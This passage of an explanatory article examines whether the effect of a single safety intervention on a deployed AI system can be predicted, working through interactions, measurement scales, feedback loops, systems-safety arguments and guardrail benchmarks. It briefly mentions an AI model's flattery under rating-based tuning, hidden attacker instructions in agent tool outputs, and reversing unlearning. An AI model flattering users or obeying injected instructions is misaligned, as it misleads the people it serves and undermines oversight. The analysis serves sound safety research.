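# Feedback and interaction effects in deployed AI systems: can the effect of a single safety intervention be predicted?

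## Interventions, interactions and feedback

A deployed AI system is a model together with the software, people and circumstances around it. In most cases relevant here, the model is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to respond to text with a reply or a request to run another program. A safety intervention is a deliberate change to the system intended to reduce harm. The obvious test is to run the system with and without the change and compare the results. How well that comparison predicts the change's effect in use depends largely on how the rest of the system is set up and how it responds to the change.

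### An assistant and its parts

An online shop might use an AI assistant to answer its customers. The model receives each customer's message after a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the shop wrote and that customers normally never see. It can use tools to look up orders and issue refunds. An output filter scans each reply for card numbers and home addresses and withholds the reply if it finds any. An employee must approve any refund above 200 euros before it is issued.

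The scaffold is the code that supplies the prompts, memory and tools and fixes the order of the steps. Many papers call the same thing a "harness". Because usage is loose, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, was written to distinguish the two terms. A monitor is any program, model or person that watches the system's inputs, outputs or actions and can flag or stop them, so the filter and the employee are both monitors. The deployed system also includes the customers and the setting of use. In a pharmacy, the same assistant would get different questions, and a wrong answer would have worse consequences.

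The shop could add a line to the system prompt, tighten the filter, train the model further so that it declines certain requests, or send every refund above 50 euros to the employee. These are all safety interventions because they are meant to make the system safer. Replacing the model with a cheaper one is not a safety intervention, but it may well change how every safeguard around it performs, which is a good part of why an intervention's effect is hard to predict. The problem is familiar to people who build agents, which are assistants that act over many steps as well as talk. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes teams that catch problems only after release and find that fixing one failure creates others.

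### What a prediction can claim

Suppose the shop tries a stricter filter for a week, and the share of replies containing private data falls from 5 per thousand to 2. Someone who concludes that the filter works could be making a claim about direction (the filter reduces leaks), about size (it prevents 3 leaks per thousand replies), or about another setting (it will keep doing so after the shop changes its model next month).

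One of these claims can fail while another holds. Knowing the direction of the effect is enough if the safeguard has no drawbacks and the only choice is whether to switch it on. A shop that must weigh prevented leaks against good replies wrongly withheld also needs to know the size of the effect, as does anyone who must show that the remaining risk is below some limit. Almost every practical use of a test depends on the claim about another setting, because the test never exactly reproduces the deployment.

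### Two prompts in four combinations

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) reports a small experiment that shows the arithmetic needed for the rest of the subject. In it, AI agents read incoming email and decide, with no human involved, whether to proceed with a link or block it. Some of the emails are phishing, messages that try to trick the recipient into giving away a password or opening something malicious. The agent gets a system prompt, which sets its role and its attitude to risk, and a user prompt, which is a template containing the email and a question about it. Litvak wrote a neutral and a security-minded version of each prompt and tested all four combinations on Gemini 3 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap Google model. The agent is scored on recall, the share of phishing emails it blocked. Differences between two percentages are given in percentage points (pp).

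| | Neutral user prompt | Security user prompt | Effect of the user prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral system prompt | 52.8% | 67.4% | +14.6 pp |
| Security system prompt | 98.5% | 85.7% | −12.8 pp |
| Effect of the system prompt | +45.7 pp | +18.3 pp | |

An experiment that varies several factors together like this has a factorial design, called "2×2" when there are two factors with two settings each. A factor's main effect is its effect averaged over the settings of the other factor. This is (45.7 + 18.3) / 2 = 32.0 pp for the system prompt and (14.6 − 12.8) / 2 = 0.9 pp for the user prompt.

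An interaction is the amount by which one factor's effect depends on the setting of another. Here the user prompt's effect goes from +14.6 to −12.8 when the system prompt changes, so the interaction is −12.8 − 14.6 = −27.4 pp. Going the other way round gives the same number: 18.3 − 45.7 = −27.4. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, a guide for epidemiologists, write the general formula as

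$$p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} + p_{00},$$

where each *p* is the rate of the outcome and the two digits say whether the first and the second factor are present. With the numbers above, 85.7 − 98.5 − 67.4 + 52.8 = −27.4. (Some textbooks on experimental design halve this figure, which is worth checking before comparing interactions between papers.)

The +0.9 can be misleading because the wording of the user prompt matters a good deal in both rows of the table, but the two effects nearly cancel when the rows have equal weight. If nine deployments in ten used the security system prompt, the average effect of the security user prompt would be about −10 pp. The average would be zero if roughly 53% did.

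Researchers compute main effects mostly because they use data efficiently. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, explain that a trial of two treatments can use every patient to judge both, and they cite a review of 44 such trials, 82% of which used the design mainly for that efficiency. They warn, however, that even a small interaction can substantially bias a main effect, which averages over patients with and without the other treatment. With no interaction, that average is an excellent summary, but if the effect reverses when the other treatment is added, it describes neither setting.

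A one-at-a-time test changes one factor and holds the others at a fixed baseline. An evaluator starting from the neutral baseline would measure three of the four cells, find gains of 14.6 and 45.7 pp, and recommend both prompts without testing them together. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineering students, recommends such sweeps as a quick first look when there are many parameters and little time, but points out that they cannot detect interactions.

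The damage depends on the baseline. A team that installed the security system prompt first and then tested the user prompt on that system would have seen the 12.8-point loss immediately. The team at risk is one that tests on a clean baseline but deploys in a different configuration. A before-and-after comparison would also miss the loss, because switching both prompts from neutral to security-minded raises recall from 52.8% to 85.7%. The team would have to test the system prompt alone to see that adding the user prompt made recall worse.

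Litvak gives neither sample sizes nor error margins for the four individual cells. If each cell used the benchmark's full set of 1,000 phishing emails, sampling error on the interaction would be around 5 points either way, far too little to account for it. A more serious gap is that Litvak reports recall, which measures only the share of phishing emails caught, without the rate at which the agent blocked legitimate mail. An agent that blocked every email would have 100% recall but be useless. Perhaps the security user prompt reduced false alarms as well as recall. The table also doesn't show why the reversal happened.

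On Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model from the same family, the security user prompt again helps under the neutral system prompt (45.1% to 71.1%, +26.0 pp) and hurts under the security system prompt (97.8% to 93.1%, −4.7 pp). A forecast based on the first model would have got the direction of both effects right but their sizes badly wrong. The main effect, now +10.6 pp, would have been a more misleading summary, since it makes the user prompt look worthwhile when it is harmful in the better of the two configurations. These results show why direction and size need separate tests, but two models from one family, tested on synthetic emails, don't establish how often predictions get the direction right and the size wrong.

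### The scale of measurement

An interaction is a departure from the result expected from the separate effects, and there is more than one way to calculate that expectation. The simplest is to add the separate gains to the baseline, which gives 52.8 + 14.6 + 45.7 = 113.1%. No agent can block more than 100% of the phishing emails, so once the system prompt alone had reached 98.5%, the interaction in percentage points was certain to be negative. Even perfect recall with both prompts would have given an interaction of −13.1 pp. The 100% ceiling therefore accounts for roughly half of the observed −27.4 pp, and the other 14.3 points are phishing emails that got through.

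Using odds avoids this impossible forecast, because odds have no upper limit. The odds are the share caught divided by the share missed, so 52.8% recall means odds of 52.8 / 47.2, or about 1.12. The security user prompt alone multiplies those odds by 1.85, and the security system prompt alone multiplies them by 58.7. If the two acted independently on this scale, the odds with both would be about 121, which is a recall of 99.2%. (Statisticians call this adding effects in log-odds, because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition.) The observed recall of 85.7% corresponds to odds of only 6, about a twentieth of the prediction, so there is still a large interaction on this scale.

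With the user prompt and the system prompt combined, 14.3% of phishing emails went unblocked. If each safeguard let through a fixed fraction of what reached it, the figure would have been 1.0%, because the user prompt alone leaves 69% of the original misses and the system prompt alone leaves about 3%.

The choice of scale can change which system has the larger interaction. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the larger one in percentage points (−30.7, against −27.4 for Gemini 3 Flash), but Gemini 3 Flash has the larger one in log-odds (about −3.0, against about −2.3).

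The same problem arises in epidemiology. VanderWeele and Knol use older data on lung cancer, where the risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.95% for smokers, 0.67% for people exposed to asbestos, and 4.50% for those with both. The joint risk is 2.99 percentage points higher than adding the separate increases in risk would predict. But it is only 41 times the baseline, while multiplying the separate risk ratios would predict about 52 times. If both factors affect the outcome, the absence of an interaction on one of these scales implies an interaction on the other. Reporting that there is an interaction is therefore not very informative unless the scale is specified. VanderWeele and Knol prefer differences for public health decisions, because differences correspond to numbers of cases, but suggest looking at both scales. The same reasoning applies to a deployed safeguard, because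 its operator has to deal with the number of missed emails.

In the phishing result, the user prompt helps in one row and hurts in the other on any scale that keeps larger values larger, because 67.4% stays above 52.8% and 85.7% stays below 98.5%. Interactions without such a reversal can disappear when the scale changes. Geneticists have had to take this distinction seriously because large databases now give them hundreds of statistically significant interactions. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) examined 188 cases in which the strength of a genetic influence on a trait appeared to differ between men and women. When they took the logarithm of the trait, 23.4% of these interactions disappeared, including one for height. For a safety intervention, the direction of the effect in each setting is thus a more reliable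 finding than the size of the interaction, and usually the one to ask about first.

The starkest interactions are compositional failures, in which unsafe behaviour appears only when changes that are each safe alone are active together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented bank. One update to an agent's prompt adds Bob to a group of authorised people, and a separate update to its memory adds an account that this group may use. Bob can get at the money only when both updates are active, because he needs the authority as well as the account. The phishing result falls short of a compositional failure. The two security prompts together catch less than the best single change, but still far more than two neutral prompts.

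### Feedback

In the phishing experiment, the verdict on one email did not affect the next. Deployed systems have feedback loops, which are chains of causes in which a system's output changes its own later input. In a reinforcing loop, a change leads to further change in the same direction. If the shop tunes its assistant on customer ratings, and customers rate agreeable replies highly, the tuning makes the assistant more agreeable, which earns it more high ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which the company withdrew within days because of its flattery, drew partly on such ratings. In a balancing loop, a change leads to change in the opposite direction, as when customers respond to a stricter filter by rephrasing their requests, and the filter then catches less. Neither term implies that a loop is beneficial, since a balancing loop can weaken a safeguard as well as correct an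 error. The two kinds can be told apart by tracing a small increase once around the loop to see whether it returns as a further increase or as a decrease.

The closed-loop effect of an intervention is its effect after the other parts of the system have responded to it. Suppose the shop lowers the threshold for human approval of refunds from 200 euros to 50. Replaying last month's refunds under the new rule, with an employee who spends as long on each case as before, would measure the effect without any such response. In practice, the employee now has several times as many cases and may spend less time on each, including the large ones. The closed-loop effect could therefore be smaller than the effect measured in the replay, or conceivably negative.

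Interaction and feedback are easy to confuse because in both cases a safeguard performs differently than its test suggested. In an interaction, the safeguard's effect depends on another setting. This dependence exists at a single moment, so a tester could find it by trying more combinations of settings. Feedback is a response over time, and finding it requires letting the system run or simulating the people and programs that respond. Either can occur without the other. For example, if a filter's benefit fades from 10 points to 4 as customers learn how it works, and fades by the same amount under every system prompt, there is feedback but no interaction.

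Interactions and feedback can also combine, as the phishing results suggest. Suppose a company's staff respond to every missed phishing email by adding more security language to the user prompt. Under the neutral system prompt, this would create a balancing loop, in which misses lead to more security language, which reduces misses. Under the security system prompt, it would create a reinforcing loop, in which the added language leads to more misses, if further additions kept having the same effect as the first. Whether the same sensible response helped would therefore depend on the system prompt, which the staff may not even have looked at. This is only a thought experiment, because the actual experiment tested just one step of added wording.

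The main question is when we can predict the direction and size of a single safety intervention's effect on a deployed system, and whether that effect will hold in other settings. A related question is what evidence such a prediction needs and what resources it takes to gather that evidence.

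## The case that safety belongs to the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has spent decades arguing against the traditional engineering view that a system is safe if its parts are reliable, and that engineers can therefore make it safer by improving one part at a time. Some AI safety researchers have taken up her ideas.

### Accidents in which no part fails

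*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes an accident at an English chemical plant. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the software should leave every setting as it was and sound an alarm. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, so the software froze the settings and sounded the alarm. The catalyst had just gone in, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The water flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped through a relief valve into the air.

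Every part did what its specification required. The freezing rule was itself a safety measure. It preserves a safe state when the reactor is running steadily, which is most of the plant's working day, but a dangerous one just after the catalyst goes in. This is an interaction, because the rule's effect depends on the stage of the process. The rule would have passed a test during steady running.

The Mars Polar Lander was lost in a similar way. Its landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which engineers knew was normal. The software's designers had been told that such a signal meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early and the craft crashed. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) calls this a component interaction accident rather than a component failure accident, since better legs or more dependable software would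 not have prevented it.

Leveson bases her argument on a distinction between reliability and safety. Reliability is the probability that a part meets its specification over time and under given conditions, so an engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench. Safety is the absence of unacceptable losses, and whether a valve contributes to such a loss depends on what it is connected to. Leveson therefore argues that the "safety of the valve" is meaningless without its context. She calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts interact.

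She also treats safety as a control problem. An accident happens when a system's controls fail to handle a broken part, an outside disturbance or a harmful combination of normal behaviours. These controls include procedures, managers and regulators as well as software. An investigator who takes this view asks which constraint nobody enforced. At the chemical plant, nobody made sure that the cooling kept pace with the reaction.

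Safeguards can themselves cause problems. Leveson cites a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its control software to protect against software errors. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the extra code that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

A safe outcome can also mislead people about whether a system is safe. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized near Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. A few years earlier, a sister ship had crossed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and arrived without incident. The *Herald* was in shallow water, and water could move freely across its undivided car deck. The people who decided the ship's design, schedule and loading each acted sensibly on what they knew, but none of them could see how their decisions would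 combine.

These cases show that such accidents happen, but not how often a safeguard that passes its own test goes wrong in use, because Leveson chose them to illustrate a type of accident. Each harmful combination is simple enough to describe in a few sentences, so an analyst with the whole design might have found it in advance. Leveson developed a hazard-analysis procedure, STPA, for that purpose. But she also thinks that some modern systems have become too complex for their designers to foresee everything that can happen.

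### The complex-systems version

In AI safety, the argument often takes a more general form from the study of complex systems, such as power grids, financial markets and ant colonies. Reductionism means taking a system apart, studying each part and combining the results. This works if separating the parts doesn't change how they behave. In a highly connected system, separating them does change their behavior, because each part normally responds to the others.

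Studying the parts in pairs may not be enough either. Ten safeguards that can each be on or off form 45 pairs but 1,024 combinations of settings, and a failure may occur only when three or more safeguards are set a particular way. Proponents of this view advise looking for many contributing factors instead of a single root cause. They also expect engineers to discover most failure modes through experience, because engineers usually can't tell from a system's structure how it will fail.

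One reply is that this criticism applies only to crude reductionism that simply adds the parts together. Epidemics involve feedback, but epidemiologists can still forecast them with a model built from parts. They divide a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people, write down how each group affects the others, and run the model forward in time. The forecasts have error margins, but most purposes, such as a shop's choice between two filters, don't require certainty.

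This reply seems right to the extent that someone knows how the parts affect one another. Epidemiologists have learned this through long study of how diseases spread. But in a new AI deployment, often nobody has measured how much less carefully employees work once a filter is in place, or how quickly customers learn to get round it. The complex-systems argument is therefore a good reason not to add up separately measured effects by default, but it goes much too far if it claims that analysis by parts can't work.

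### What the model cannot see

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that a model can lack the information needed to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. A phishing email may say only that a deadline is near and that the recipient should open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the attachment, which isn't in the model's input. Better training can't supply this missing information, so the model would have to refuse to write any emails to be sure of not helping with phishing.

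The same difficulty arises with disinformation. Someone can ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly sit outside the model, where the missing facts are available. An email scanner can inspect the attachment, for example, and a company that reviews an account's last few hundred requests has more evidence of the user's purpose than a model judging one request.

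Their claim is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and think it makes sense to train the model to refuse to produce it. They originally made a second exception for sexual images of people who had not consented, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that the model can't know whether someone consented. They still think a blanket refusal to generate nudity is worthwhile, because users lose far less from it than from a refusal to write emails.

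That last judgement weakens the slogan in their title. If a blanket refusal is worthwhile for some requests, the case for it depends on how much legitimate use it would block, which varies by type of request. When the harm is visible in the request itself, or refusing would block little legitimate use, changing only the model could have a fairly predictable effect on its output.

The argument also depends on the model's task. An agent that writes an email and builds the web page linked in it has access to both parts of a phishing attack. Even then, the agent may not have enough information to determine whether the attack is real or a company's exercise for its own staff.

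### One model in two clinics

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make the most formal version of the case. They write a deployed system's behaviour as

$$B = f(M, S, C),$$

where *M* is the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), *S* is the scaffold, including the user interface, and *C* is the context, meaning the users, the task and the oversight.

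They illustrate this with two imagined deployments of one model in clinical work. Deployment A passes each question straight to the model and returns its first reply. Deployment B has a scaffold that makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medication and allergies before it recommends anything. If a clinician asks whether two drugs are safe together, A answers from the question alone, while B gives no answer until it has the missing facts.

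A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence could in principle determine it. The behavior of these two deployments is not identifiable from tests of the model alone. Their weights are identical, so any such test must give the same result for both, even though they behave differently. More data from these tests wouldn't help. The tester has to fix the scaffold and context, or show that they make no difference.

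Vishwarupe and colleagues want researchers to say whether their evidence concerns the trained model, single replies to fixed inputs, whole conversations or a working deployment, and to limit their claims accordingly. They don't conclude that testing models is useless. They also examined 16 well-known benchmarks and found that none scored whether a reply helps the user check it. Much of the evidence people cite about deployed systems therefore comes from tests of single replies.

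Companies already test their products on real users, but Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the resulting data cover what the company wants, such as clicks and completed tasks, and may not reveal whether users can check an answer. This is a fair criticism of common practice, though a company could also count leaked addresses or wrongly issued refunds in the same test.

The argument has a more important gap when it comes to predicting interventions. It shows that evidence about *M* can't determine *B*, but a safety team often needs to know only how much *B* will change when *M* changes. Suppose the rate of harmful replies were the sum of contributions from the model, scaffold and context, and one clinic had 6 harmful replies per thousand while the other had 4. If retraining reduced the model's contribution by 2 per thousand, the clinics' rates would fall to 4 and 2. A tester could predict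 that reduction without knowing either clinic's total.

The non-identifiability argument therefore applies to the effects of interventions only when *f* contains interactions. Litvak's phishing agents showed a large interaction, and Vishwarupe and colleagues report another from 180 transcripts. In their study, a scaffold greatly improved one model's support for checking answers but had no detectable effect on a second model's. The usual size of such interactions has to be measured, because it can't be derived from a general *f*.

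### When other things do not stay equal

Feedback creates a separate problem. Employees check more carefully after a bad week, and attackers reuse tricks that worked. A safeguard that changes the amount of harm therefore changes their behaviour too, which changes the harm again. Other conditions don't stay equal in use, as they do in a controlled test.

A linear model makes the closed-loop effect easy to calculate. Let *a* be the direct effect of the safeguard, with all responses held fixed, and let *y* be its closed-loop effect. Suppose that each unit of change in the outcome causes responses that change the outcome by a further *g* units. The number *g* is the loop gain. It is negative for a balancing loop and positive for a reinforcing one. The total effect is the direct effect plus the response, so

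$$y = a + gy \quad\text{and hence}\quad y = \frac{a}{1-g}.$$

Suppose a new filter would directly prevent 10 leaks of customer data a week, but employees relax their own checks enough to let one more leak through for every leak by which the weekly total falls. Then *g* = −1, and the closed-loop effect is 10 / 2 = 5 leaks prevented a week, half the direct effect.

Suppose instead that fraudsters learn a trick from each leak that leads, on average, to another half a leak. Then *g* = 0.5, and the closed-loop effect is 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20 leaks prevented, twice the direct effect. The filter directly prevents 10 leaks, which prevents 5 copies, which prevents another 2.5, and so on, and the sum approaches 20.

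The formula gives the value at which the effect would settle, but the system may not reach it. With *g* = −1, employees who react fully to last week's figures become less careful after a good week and more careful after a bad one, so the reduction keeps alternating between 10 and 0. If they move only halfway towards their full response each week, the reduction settles at 5. With *g* at 1 or above, each round of feedback is at least as large as the last, so the effect grows until something outside the linear model stops it.

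How accurately someone needs to know *g* depends heavily on its value:

| Loop gain *g* | Closed-loop effect | Effect if *g* is really 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50*a* | 0.53*a* |
| 0 | 1.00*a* | 1.11*a* |
| 0.5 | 2.00*a* | 2.50*a* |
| 0.8 | 5.00*a* | 10.00*a* |

A rough estimate of the gain, *g*, is good enough in a balancing loop, but in a strongly reinforcing loop a small error in *g* can double the forecast. In both cases, 1 − *g* is positive as long as *g* is below 1, so a simple loop of this kind can shrink or enlarge a safeguard's benefit but can't turn it into a harm.

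### The thermostat problem

A loop can also hide a cause from anyone who studies only a system's records. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, demonstrates this with simulated control systems of which a thermostat is the everyday example. In thermostat terms, the simplest one has a heating output *O*, a temperature *P*, a target temperature *R*, and a disturbance *D* that stands for the weather:

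$$\frac{dO}{dt} = k(R-P), \qquad P = O + D.$$

The controller increases the heating while the room is too cold and reduces it while the room is too warm, at a speed set by *k*. With a fixed target and slowly changing weather, the temperature barely moves.

Kennaway ran the simulation for 1,000 seconds and calculated the correlations. Heating and temperature had a correlation of 0.002, even though the heating directly affects the temperature. Weather and heating had a correlation of −0.999, even though the weather affects the heating only through the temperature. An analyst who had only these records might conclude that heating doesn't warm the room and that the boiler has a weather sensor.

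Many methods for finding causes in observational data assume that a cause will be correlated with its effect, because two influences rarely cancel out exactly by chance. But a controller is designed to produce this cancellation, so collecting more records doesn't remove it.

The same thing could happen at the online shop if its safety team adjusted the output filter every day to keep leaks near 2 per thousand replies. The team would tighten the filter when many people tried to extract data and loosen it when few did. After a year, a manager reading the logs would see that strictness had risen and fallen with the attacks while the leak rate stayed flat. The manager might conclude that strictness has no effect on leaks and remove a filter that was preventing most of them.

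Less skilful regulation doesn't solve the problem. In a passage that Washington Monthly quotes, the economist Nick Rowe imagines a driver who presses the accelerator harder on hills to keep a constant speed. If the driver does this badly, the speed will vary, but the variation reflects the driver's misjudgements and still doesn't reveal the accelerator's true effect.

Deliberate changes are more informative. The shop could measure the filter's direct effect by switching it off for a small random share of replies and comparing leaks before the team had time to react. It could also look for the regulator itself. Kennaway describes the Test for the Controlled Variable, in which an experimenter pushes on something that ought to affect the outcome. The push has to be small and slow enough for the regulator to handle. If the outcome moves much less than expected, something is probably counteracting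 the push, and the experimenter can look for whatever moved in the opposite direction. So if a safeguard appears to have no effect, that may be the first sign that someone is responding to it.

Once the regulator is known, the closed-loop effect can be easy to predict. If the shop installs a second filter and the team still aims for 2 leaks per thousand, the team will loosen the first filter until leaks return to that level. The second filter will then have almost no effect on leaks, but fewer good replies will be withheld, a benefit that people who measure only leaks will miss.

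The effect also depends on what the regulator measures. A candle beside a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, because the thermostat responds to its own temperature and turns down the heating. Similarly, if the shop's team watches the leak rate across all languages, a new filter that works only in English could lead the team to loosen the general filter. The overall rate would stay the same, but customers writing in other languages would have more of their data leaked.

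### When people rely on a safeguard

People may also respond to the safeguard itself, whatever happens to total harm. In an invented example, a firm uses an AI assistant to draft contracts. Each month its employees send out 1,000 drafts without checking them, and 2% of these, or 20 drafts, contain a harmful error. A new safeguard reduces the rate to 1%. The employees hear that the assistant is safer and start sending more drafts unchecked.

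| Unchecked drafts a month | Harmful errors at 1% | Change from the original 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | −10 |
| 1,500 | 15 | −5 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 30 | +10 |

The break-even point is 2,000 unchecked drafts, because halving the error rate offsets doubling the number of drafts. Beyond it, unchecked drafts cause more harm in total than before, even though each one is safer. In general, a safeguard that removes a fraction *r* of the harm per use breaks even when use grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − *r*). Growth of about 11% cancels the benefit of a safeguard that removes 10% of the harm, while use must grow tenfold to cancel the benefit of one that removes 90%. Reliance is therefore most dangerous when people believe a weak safeguard is strong.

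The table leaves out what happened to the additional drafts before. If employees used to check them and 0.5% still contained a harmful error, the comparison should include those errors. The break-even point then rises to 3,000 unchecked drafts, because the original 1,000 drafts used to cause 20 errors and the 2,000 additional ones caused 10. If the additional drafts are new work, the firm also gets some benefit from them, which a count of errors doesn't measure.

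Total harm can rise here because employees are responding to the assistant's reputation. If they responded only to the total number of harmful errors, and relaxed only when it fell, they could not keep relaxing until the total was higher than before, because by then they would have no reason to be relaxed. This holds even if the response isn't linear, although delays could make the total overshoot for a while. It therefore helps to know what information people get before predicting how they will respond. Employees who see a monthly count of harmful errors may respond differently from those who have only read an announcement about the new safeguard.

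### Predicting the response

The systems view gives a sound reason to distrust forecasts that ignore how the rest of the system responds to an intervention, but those responses may be predictable. Leveson makes this point about organisations, where safety precautions tend to weaken as people look for quicker and cheaper ways to work. She draws on the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen to argue that this adaptation isn't random and so "should be predictable and potentially controllable".

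An unknown loop gain can sometimes be measured. Suppose a short test finds that a filter directly prevents 10 leaks a week, but after three months of ordinary use the reduction is 7. Rearranging the formula gives *g* = 1 − *a*/*y* = 1 − 10/7, or about −0.43. If the shop then tests another safeguard with a direct effect of 4 leaks a week, it can forecast a closed-loop effect of 4 / 1.43, or about 2.8 leaks a week.

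This forecast depends on strong assumptions. The drop from 10 to 7 must come from people's responses, not from, say, a rise in attacks during the same three months. People must also respond to the second safeguard as they did to the first, which is plausible if they are reacting to the number of leaks but much less so if they are reacting to an announcement. The shop can check the forecast once the second safeguard is in use, and a large error would show that at least one assumption was wrong.

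The first measurement is the hardest to get because it takes three months, during which the safeguard may be working less well than it did in its test. Until then, the shop might be able to establish only that the response is balancing and depends on the leaks themselves. That would be enough to predict a settled benefit of between zero and 10 leaks prevented a week. With a reinforcing loop, even a fairly good estimate of the gain can leave a wide range. If the gain is between 0.7 and 0.9, the same filter could eventually prevent between 33 and 100 leaks a week.

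## The case for judging interventions separately

There are two main replies to the systems view. One is that many safeguards have much the same effect wherever people install them, so testing a safeguard on its own is a good enough basis for action. The other is that experimenters can measure interactions as they measure anything else.

### Changing the model or its surroundings

In May 2024, Cullen O'Keefe answered Narayanan and Kapoor with "AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property", an essay in *Jural Networks*, his newsletter on AI and law. He thinks they make several important points and some incorrect ones. He argues that sometimes it makes sense to change the model, and sometimes to change the system or the setting around it. He says finding the best place to intervene takes skill and careful thought in each case, and he objects to blanket statements that rule out either approach.

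In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that training models to behave well isn't useless. They give memorised copyrighted text as an example of something a model shouldn't produce, whatever the user wants it for. They also think it makes sense to study models alone when the concern is people relying on wrong answers, for example about an election. The main disagreement is over how often the model is the best place to intervene.

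O'Keefe's position is stronger than it first looks because a change can have a predictable effect even where nobody knows the total harm, as with the two clinics. So a developer whose model runs in thousands of businesses can act without studying each one, provided the change reduces harm in nearly all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend judging the release of a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already pose.

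Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have good reason to build safeguards into the model itself, because the weights are the only part they can change. A filter on the developer's servers has no effect on a copy that runs elsewhere, and whoever runs the copy can delete any safeguard in the surrounding software.

Even there, the choice of method matters. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, describes removing harmful material from the training data as promising for open-weight models. This seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. "Unlearning", which trains a finished model to suppress a dangerous ability, is more fragile. An update to the report three months earlier (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,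 2025) cites research that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 training examples. A company that keeps its weights private is less exposed to such tampering and can also monitor how each customer uses the model.

### The same guardrails on six models

A safety team choosing a safeguard needs evidence that it does much the same thing on different systems. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide some in *Guardian Agent Bench*. They wrote 580 scenarios in which an agent has to use simulated tools to handle a request about email, calendars, customer service, finance or company data. In one, a customer asks for all orders from the past 30 days, and the agent has to look up the customer and today's date before it requests the list.

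In 182 of the scenarios, something is wrong with the tool output. For example, an order list may contain three orders while its summary counts five, and the agent should point out the discrepancy rather than invent the missing two. Other scenarios contain error messages or hidden instructions from an attacker. The agent passes only if it makes the right tool calls and gives a correct answer.

The guardrails are three checks that run before each tool call. They look for missing or invalid details, necessary steps the agent has skipped, and irrelevant or repeated calls. If a check fails, the agent gets an explanation and can try again up to twice before the guardrail blocks the call and alerts a person. As an alternative defence, Naik and colleagues added safety instructions to the system prompt. Each figure below is the change in the overall score, in points out of 100, compared with the same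 agent without either defence.

| Model | Safety instructions | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.4 | +5.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | −0.3 | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +5.5 | +7.7 |

The two other models, Qwen3-Max and GPT-OSS-120B, fall within the same ranges. The guardrails helped all six. Someone who had seen the results for any five models could have predicted the direction for the sixth, though not the size, since the largest gain is nearly three times the smallest. The same person would have had much less to go on with the safety instructions, which did almost nothing for three strong models and a good deal for DeepSeek. (GPT-5.2 Pro's loss of 0.3 points amounts to about two scenarios, too few to show that the instructions do harm.)

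Naik and colleagues think the strong models already follow the rules in the instructions, while DeepSeek often picks the wrong tool and so benefits from being told how to choose. If so, this interaction was partly foreseeable. Each model's mix of errors changed by little more than 3 percentage points between the study's three scaffolds, so a team could measure that mix once and use it to guess which defence would help.

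Without guardrails, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of the 580 scenarios. The guardrails turned 30 of those failures into passes and wrongly blocked the agent in 2 of the 429 scenarios it had passed. Some of the 30 might have passed on a second run anyway, because models' answers are partly random. But randomness would also turn passes into failures, and only 2 scenarios changed in that direction. An effect can be dependable without being large, since the agent still failed 123 scenarios, about one in five, with the guardrails on.

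There are two reasons to be cautious about this consistency. First, Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the scenarios, ran the guardrails and judged the results, so the guardrails and the judge may make the same mistakes about what counts as a correct tool call. Human checks reduce this concern, because two people had to approve every scenario and the judge agreed with human ratings in 56 of 60 sampled cases. Second, most of the errors are ordinary incompetence, such as booking a meeting without checking for conflicts, so the results don't establish that the same guardrails would stop a determined attacker.

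Naik and colleagues tested the guardrails in only one scaffold, LlamaIndex. They stress that each model's score without guardrails hardly depends on the scaffold, with a spread of at most 3.7 points for any model. But a stable score doesn't guarantee that a safeguard's effect is stable. Moving from the LangChain scaffold to Vectara's raised GPT-5.2 Pro's score by 2.4 points and lowered Gemini 3 Pro's by 2.4. That 4.8-point difference is about as large as a typical gain from the guardrails, but sampling error could account for it, so it isn't good evidence for or against an interaction between model and scaffold.

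They also compared each defence separately with an undefended agent. Using both defences would probably improve DeepSeek's result by less than 13.2 points, the sum of the two separate gains, because both correct the choice of tool and an error can be corrected only once.

### Layers of safeguards

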